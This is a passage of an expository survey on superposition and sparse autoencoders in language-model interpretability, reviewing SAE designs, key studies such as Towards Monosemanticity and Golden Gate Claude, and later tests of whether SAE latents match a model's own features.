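Gurnee and colleagues considered "social security" the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The example is good evidence that a model can spread one recognisable feature over several polysemantic neurons, but weaker evidence that the model has more features than dimensions, since they tested only 21 compound words in layers with thousands of neurons. They also warn that a probe may need several neurons even when none of them is polysemantic. For example, a probe for "living female soccer player" might need one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer.

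### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. Having more features than neurons would make some neurons polysemantic, but polysemanticity can also occur without the extra features. Lecomte and colleagues found that chance at the start of training can cause it. Rotation is a simpler possible cause. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles and fit into two dimensions, but each coordinate responds to both features.

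Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to represent several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word. A neuron that activates on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might just be detecting the word. A neuron could also respond to a single property that people have no name for, in which case the inputs that activate it would look unrelated to them. Whether such a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether a feature has to be something people understand.

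Elhage and colleagues presented superposition as a hypothesis about real networks. Barez and colleagues still described it as a hypothesis for large language models in November 2026, and other researchers challenged it more directly that year. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, the right set of new axes will separate them. If there are more features than dimensions, no set of axes has enough directions, so researchers need a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions in the layer. Elhage and colleagues recognised this as a sparse coding problem, like the one Olshausen and Field had posed for image patches. They expected it to be a major engineering challenge in a large language model because there would be millions of neurons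 and billions of recorded activations for each. Researchers also wouldn't know in advance how many features to look for.

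## Sparse autoencoder latents as features, 2022 to 2024

In a 2022 interim report, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for more feature directions than a layer has dimensions. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on their own language models. At first, most researchers called an SAE's units "features". In this section, those units are called latents, even where a study used the older word, and "feature" means something the language model itself represents.

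### Encoder, decoder and loss

In symbols, when an SAE receives an activation vector x from the language model, latent i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and the rebuilt vector, with decoder directions dᵢ and a constant c, is

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c.

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the biases bᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constant to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

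L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' activations, so training pushes most latents to zero on most inputs. If the directions could have any length, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing x̂ by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1.

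Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make the same trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity as sparse coding. Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best coefficients for each image patch, while an SAE's encoder computes them in one step. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the SAE partly because it is the weaker method. A long search might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like a layer of the model, so it should be about as able as the model to extract features from superposition.

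A latent's encoder weights, which determine when it is active, can differ from its decoder direction. This helps when features overlap. Suppose a model has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first latent's encoder weights were also (1, 0), its activation would be 0.6 when only the second feature was present. With encoder weights (1, −0.75), its activation is 1 for the first feature and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second, while its decoder direction is still (1, 0).

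### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

An example SAE has three latents in two dimensions. Its decoder directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three vectors, every bias is −0.5, and the constant is zero. The language model's activation vector is 2d₁ = (2, 0), so a perfect SAE would activate latent 1 at a strength of 2.

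| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| After adding the bias | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| After ReLU | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only latent 1 is active, which is correct. Its activation is 1.5, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which has the right direction but is too small.

The negative bias keeps noise from activating latents. If the activation vector is only a bit of noise, such as (0, 0.4), its dot product with d₂ is about 0.35, so latent 2 would be active without the bias. The bias prevents this by subtracting 0.5 from every dot product, which also lowers the correct activations.

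The L1 penalty pushes in the same direction. If only latent 1 is active, with strength a, the loss on (2, 0) is (2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best value of a is 1.5, which gives a loss of 1.75, compared with 2 for the perfect reconstruction. When a latent acts alone, its best activation is therefore λ/2 below the feature's strength, or zero if the feature is weaker than λ/2.

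In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage". Their gated SAE determines which latents are active separately from how strongly each one activates. Two simpler designs, also meant to reduce shrinkage, followed within months.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and no bias, the activations in the example are 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On the noise vector, however, TopK keeps latent 2 at 0.35, because with k = 1 it always keeps one activation. Gao and colleagues thought that forcing every token to use the same number of latents was probably a mistake. A later variant, Batch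 TopK, fixes the total number of active latents across many tokens, so some tokens can use more than others.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also reports a test of whether TopK had removed shrinkage. The test held the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for activation values that gave a more accurate reconstruction. The values tended to rise in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two designs, so shrinkage was not the only weakness of the ReLU design.

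*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) applied the JumpReLU activation function to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. With no bias and a threshold of 0.5, the SAE gives 2 for the vector (2, 0) and 0 for the noise, both correct. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate.

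The threshold is hard to train because moving it slightly changes nothing for a given input unless some activation lies exactly on it, so the ordinary derivative is zero. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimated its slope from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold. Training then raises a threshold when the activations just above it each reduce the reconstruction error by less than λ. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2026 use the L1 version mainly as a baseline.

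### Apostrophes and Arabic script

The first results on language models came from the L1 design. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used the same vector to encode and decode each latent, partly so it would be clear which vector to interpret.

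They scored the latents using a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised for neurons. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of it. The model then uses that description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, latents in the early layers scored well above neurons, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. Scores varied widely even among the first five latents in one SAE, which are in arbitrary order. The latent described as "Instances of the letter 'W'" scored 0.55, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

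Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the predicted likelihood of "s", which often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's", fell more than that of any other token. The latent did not respond to every apostrophe, and they found other latents for contractions such as "I'll" and "don't".

They also tried changing a model's answer. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran a second sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved the latents' activations and copied some of them into the first run. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the second sentence. This result is more persuasive than a good description of the latents would be, because the SAE was trained without any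 information about the task.

Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study a few weeks later, on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They had first hoped to avoid superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once. The neurons still came out polysemantic, because training minimizes loss and a neuron that detects several contexts can give a lower loss than one that detects a single context. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron detects one context, the model can assign probability 1 to the correct token in that context and ⅓ in each of the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it detects two of the contexts, the model can assign probability ½ to the correct token in every context, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and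 colleagues instead kept the model unchanged and trained a second network to decompose its activations.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) describes SAEs of various sizes trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrates on one with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest. The latent was not active on the Arabic prefix "al-", which activated a different latent. No neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those examples contained Arabic. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

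These cases were hand-picked, so Adam Jermyn, one of the team, also scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations rather than only the strongest. The median score for neurons was 0, a score meaning he could not even guess what a neuron represented. The median for latents was 12, and any score above 8 counted as "quite interpretable".

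An SAE could in principle find patterns in text that the model merely passes along. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the latents each responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Training the transformer had therefore put structure into the activations that did not come from the text alone. The researchers left open whether that structure consists of features or whether features are only a convenient way to describe it.

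### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

A one-layer model is a poor guide to commercial models, so the next step was to test SAEs on a larger model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated across 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents was 2% in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live latents.

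The live latents included far more abstract ones than before. One was active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python code, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represented errors in code generally. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

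Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 latents and 100 neurons, all chosen at random, and then tried to predict their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The random choice makes this stronger evidence than the showcase examples, although neurons are a weak baseline because researchers already knew they were polysemantic. The latents also didn't simply duplicate neurons. For 82% of a sample of latents from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

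The best-known latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent's activation at ten times the highest value they had recorded, the model described itself as the bridge.

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this latent turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic had changed only the model's activations, without retraining it or adding hidden instructions.

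The demonstration made SAEs famous and left little doubt that the direction can push the model's output towards the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use, where its activation never reaches ten times the recorded maximum. The Arabic experiment was a better test of a latent's ordinary role because it reduced the latent from its natural value to zero.

### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

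Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of the latents were dead. To keep latents from dying, they started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents could die in their tests.

Gao and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Earlier studies had compared the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the activations entirely. By that measure, the SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* preserved 79% of its layer's contribution, and the one on GPT-4 scored 98.2%. But deleting the whole residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate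 the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch, which was 10% of what GPT-4's pretraining had used. That figure makes it much harder to claim that the SAE's latents capture nearly everything that matters.

Better reconstruction would not establish that an SAE's latents are meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal no structure. They therefore also checked whether the SAEs contained latents for 61 properties that they expected a model to represent, such as the language of a text. Larger SAEs generally did better, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also reported that many of the activations they sampled at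 random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

### How a latent gets its name

An SAE's latents are numbered, and people label them after looking at what activates them. For example, people gave latent 31,164,353 the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Labeling millions of latents requires help from other models. Researchers usually start with the examples that activate a latent most strongly, then use a model to generate and score a description, and sometimes finish by steering with the latent.

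The examples that activate a latent most strongly can make it look more specific than it is, as they did for neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched the label, but weak ones matched less well. The bridge latent, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The model may be representing a loose association, or the SAE may have mixed two features together, and it is impossible to tell which from the examples alone.

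A description that is too broad can still get a high automated score. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored highly. Suppose the test has five passages with "don't stop" and five random passages without the word "stop". The description "stop" then predicts all ten correctly. Passages with phrases like "the next stop" would show that the description is too broad, but they are rare in random text. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

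The opposite error, in which a latent is inactive even though its concept is present, is harder to measure. Measuring it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, and Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to produce one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports latents that fail to activate on seemingly arbitrary cases of the concept they otherwise track.

Descriptions drawn from examples also concern only the encoder, since they depend on when the latent is active. Steering tests the decoder direction, which researchers add to the model's activations. A latent can do well on one test and badly on the other. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a small extra penalty on an SAE's weights roughly doubled the steering success rate but hardly changed the average automated score. A label that has passed only the automated test is therefore a claim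 about what activates the latent, and gives little information about how the latent affects the model's output.

### From "feature" to "latent"

Cunningham et al. distinguished the model's unknown "network features" from the "dictionary features" that the SAE learns, and hoped that each network feature would closely match a dictionary feature. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. called the SAE's units simply "features". Anthropic's public announcement described the units as concepts found in the "mind" of Claude.

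"Latent" was already a common word for an autoencoder's hidden variables. Gao and colleagues used it throughout their June 2024 paper without arguing for it. They also called GPT-4's activation vector a "residual stream latent". The DeepMind team still wrote "features" in its JumpReLU paper that July.

The same team changed its terminology in August with *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and parts of a third. They called the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the language model might contain, and acknowledged in a footnote that earlier papers, including their own, had used "feature" for both. They still wrote "more than 30 million learned features" in the introduction.

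Lewis Smith, a member of the team, made the full argument soon afterwards in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*. He distinguished three meanings of the word: a property of the input, such as being in English; the pattern of activity by which a network represents that property; and an element of an SAE's dictionary. He wrote that using one word for all three is sloppy at best, and at worst is "begging the question" of whether SAEs work.

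Smith used numbers as an example. One can ask whether a network represents numbers at all and, if so, how many dimensions it uses and what shape the representation has. Whether any latent in a particular SAE describes that representation well is a separate question. A network might represent numbers in a way that no single latent captures, which is hard to express simply in the old vocabulary.

The change caught on only partly. *A is for Absorption* adopted "latents" within weeks, but Barez and colleagues still wrote "SAE features" and "dead features" in 2026. The newer word does make it possible to state claims such as the title of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). That paper studies latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which are hard to interpret and which some researchers had suspected were a by-product of training. After the part of the activation space that these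 latents covered was removed, a newly trained SAE learned almost no dense latents. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the language model's activations, a conclusion the experiment could have contradicted.

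## Tests of whether latents are a model's own features, 2024 to 2026

From late 2024, researchers tested whether SAE latents are features of the language model under study, meaning things the model itself represents. If they are, SAEs of different sizes or with different random starting weights should find the same latents. The latents should also depend on the model's training, and each should have one meaning and a predictable effect.

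A failed test can mean that the model has a definite list of features that the SAE did not recover, or that no such list exists. The evidence for the first explanation is much stronger, but some results are hard to explain without the second.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a latent in a small SAE can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, split into separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* gives another example from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, where one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm, since anyone who wants a latent for the letter can use the two together.

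The same paper describes a worse problem, absorption. The researchers prompted the model Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and looked for latents that tracked each letter. Latent 6510 in one SAE seemed to detect words that start with "S", but it was not active on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers had located with a linear probe. This component was about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

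Removing latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085, removing the rest of that latent had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "snake" then has the vector (1, 0), and "short", which has both features, has (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents to rebuild "short", each with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 (taking λ as 1). If the second latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild "short" alone with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The first latent must then be inactive on "short" but still active on "snake", and encoder weights of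 (1, −1) give it activations of 0 and 1 respectively. Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower, even though its "starts with S" latent makes an arbitrary exception for "short".

This absorption works because "short" always starts with "S". The researchers confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four made-up features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, it absorbed one into the other. Each made-up feature had its own direction, so the error came from the SAE and not from a lack of true features to find.

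Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the researchers tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. No Gemma Scope SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. A latent that seems to track deception could similarly fail to activate on some cases of deception, and someone who looked only at examples that activate it would miss those failures.

### SAEs of different sizes

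If latents keep splitting as SAEs grow, researchers have to decide which size is right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction added missing information, while one that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured.

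Both outcomes were common. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", so small SAEs are incomplete.

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. The sparsity penalty can cause this too. An SAE with six latents could have one for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes, so two would be active for a blue square. With nine latents, it could have one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one would be active.

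Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

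GPT-2 may still have a single feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to him. Related features may also have similar directions. The direction for Einstein would then partly decompose into "science" and "German" even if the model used it as one unit.

Small SAEs are incomplete, but this is a limitation of the tool, because a larger SAE can fill the gaps. The combinations cast some doubt on the list of features itself, because "Einstein" and "scientist" are both reasonable units, and the SAE's size and sparsity penalty affect which of them it contains. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

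### Different random seeds

Researchers choose an SAE's size deliberately, but its random initial weights should not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these weights. They matched each pair's latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

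By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One appeared to represent abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the latent was active. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

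Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only their decoder directions. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of these unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

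The unstable latents also mattered less. Removing them hardly changed the SAE's reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. Their descriptions more often concerned surface details, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 made-up features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in varied directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, much as many rotated sets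 of factors fitted the images in Locatello and colleagues' proof.

The SAEs failed to find the 20 features that existed in the toy data. In GPT-2, nobody knows whether such a region contains separate features or whether the model uses the region as a whole. If the model uses it as a whole, no list of single directions would be correct, whatever tool produced it.

A latent can be stable without being a feature. Only 0.3% of the latents in SAEs with an L1 penalty were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with about the same number of active latents. Independent runs can also learn the same error, such as absorption, because it lowers the training loss.

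### SAEs trained on random networks

A latent could reappear in every run and still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this on a one-layer model by shuffling its weights, and the latents became much less interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each table of weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on both the original and randomised models.

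Heap and colleagues scored descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE with a variant of the usual automated method, in which a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, descriptions of latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits the result from the one-layer model. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

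The control suggests that latents from a random network can be easy to describe because the network still gives a word such as "free" the same starting vector every time and passes a transformed version of it from layer to layer. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is described very well by "the word 'free'". At every depth, latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

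These results undermine a common way of evaluating latents, but not the idea that models have features. The reproducibility test distinguished trained networks from randomised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly. Training the language model therefore creates structure that SAEs recover repeatedly.

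Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), a team led by Korznikov found that SAEs with parts frozen at their random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones at detecting concepts and editing a model's behaviour. If so, success at those tasks is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

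### Latents with more than one meaning

Templeton and colleagues' best-known examples from Claude 3 Sonnet were latents with one clear meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce that study's main results using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract latents and steer with them, but the effects of steering were sensitive to the layer, strength and context. Some latents activated unexpectedly, like the coffee latent in the title that activates on coffins. Latents on similar themes were hard to tell apart, and nothing in an SAE's training limits how similar two latents can be.

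A replication on a different model shows that striking examples are a poor guide to how reliable the method is elsewhere, though it can't show that the original examples were wrong. Ronge and colleagues judged that the method often falls short of what safety-critical uses require.

Average scores can hide latents with several meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test passages would probably contain neither, so it could not reveal that a description mentioning only Socrates was incomplete.

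They also object to giving every latent equal weight, because a few account for a large share of the activation. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The latents that contributed most were systematically less interpretable and more often near-duplicates.

How much this matters depends on the SAE. Suppose ten latents out of 1,000 have an interpretability score of 0.2 and the rest score 0.9. The unweighted average is 0.89. Weighted by activation, the average falls to 0.69 if those ten latents supply 30% of the activation, but only to about 0.85 if they supply 7.8%. The audit is therefore a serious warning about some SAEs, though a milder one about a typical SAE. It evaluates the SAE's latents, and mixed or duplicated latents don't imply that the model's own features are mixed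 or duplicated.

### The effects of removing a latent

A latent with one meaning should presumably also have a consistent effect on what the model does. Before picking the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of a model and its SAE to calculate which logits each latent would raise. They checked whether the top ten tokens for a latent formed a coherent group, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

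In Gemma 2, 24% of the latents passed in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the test did predict real effects. When they removed latents that had passed from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit of each latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing comparable latents that had failed changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13.

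A latent that fails this test can still be meaningful. For instance, it might affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, without favouring any particular word.

Hoang and colleagues studied how much a latent's effect varies between contexts. They removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes across all the logits. If the latent had one fixed effect, the changes would all lie along one direction. This was rare in all three types of SAE they tested.

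The effects of latents varied with the task. Latents that helped the model recall facts, such as the country a city is in, often had effects with some structure, but these usually involved several directions. Other latents were active when the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or apply a rule it had just read, and most of their effects had no simple pattern.

This is what one should expect of a copying feature, which should raise the logit of "enlarged" when that is the word to copy and the logit of a different word in another prompt. The feature could do the same job every time while its effect on the logits changed completely. These results are good evidence against treating every latent as a reliable control for one kind of output, but they are not evidence that the latents fail to correspond to features.

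### Steering and detection compared with simpler methods

Researchers could also justify latents by their usefulness, as they always had with input features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods of steering a model and detecting concepts in text. They tested SAEs at two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents.

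In the steering test, the researchers steered the model towards a concept while it answered an ordinary instruction. A second language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made it 0. This penalised steering that added the concept but made the answer less fluent or less faithful to the instruction.

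Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which adjusts the model's weights. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, a very simple method that takes the average activation vector for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it and uses the result as a direction. Difference-in-means also beat SAEs at detecting concepts.

The simpler method had an advantage because it used labelled examples of each concept, while the SAEs were trained without any. But its success shows that the activations contained a usable direction for many of these concepts, and that the latent with the matching label was a worse direction. The SAE or its labels were therefore at fault, rather than the idea that the concept has a direction.

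In a reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the labels were a large part of the problem. They chose latents by comparing the latents' activations with the tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters. The latents still did worse than prompting.

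This test used different concepts from AxBench, and they may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher. But easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement, because SAEs had mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well they included the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some latents steer well if people use labelled data to find them, but this gives up much of the advantage of a method that needs no labels.

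*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers that used SAE latents with ones that used a model's ordinary activations, on 113 datasets. The comparison included conditions in which SAEs seemed likely to help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. Classifiers based on latents won on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

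In March 2025, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAE latents to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request not in its training data. The best single latent did much worse. A combination of about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request, but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

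The probe's success shows that information about harmful intent was present in the activations and easy to read. It does not show that the model has one feature for harmful intent, because a probe can combine evidence from many features. These results are useful for deciding whether to use an SAE as a detector, but much less useful for deciding whether a list of features exists.

### Searching for unknown concepts

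All of these comparisons used concepts that people had already named. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that this explains the poor results. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and fit a direction to them, so an SAE adds little. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concepts matter.

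Suppose a newspaper wants to know why some headlines get more clicks than others. An SAE could supply thousands of latents as candidate properties, and a simple statistical model could pick out the ones that best predict clicks. People or a language model would then describe those latents, and the newspaper could test the descriptions on new headlines.

This is a good argument for SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that their latents are the model's own features. A finding that headlines posing a question get more clicks can be true whether or not the language model uses a feature for questions. Failing to find a concept would also prove little, because a larger SAE, or one with a different random seed, might have found it.

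## Features as curves and surfaces, 2024 to 2026

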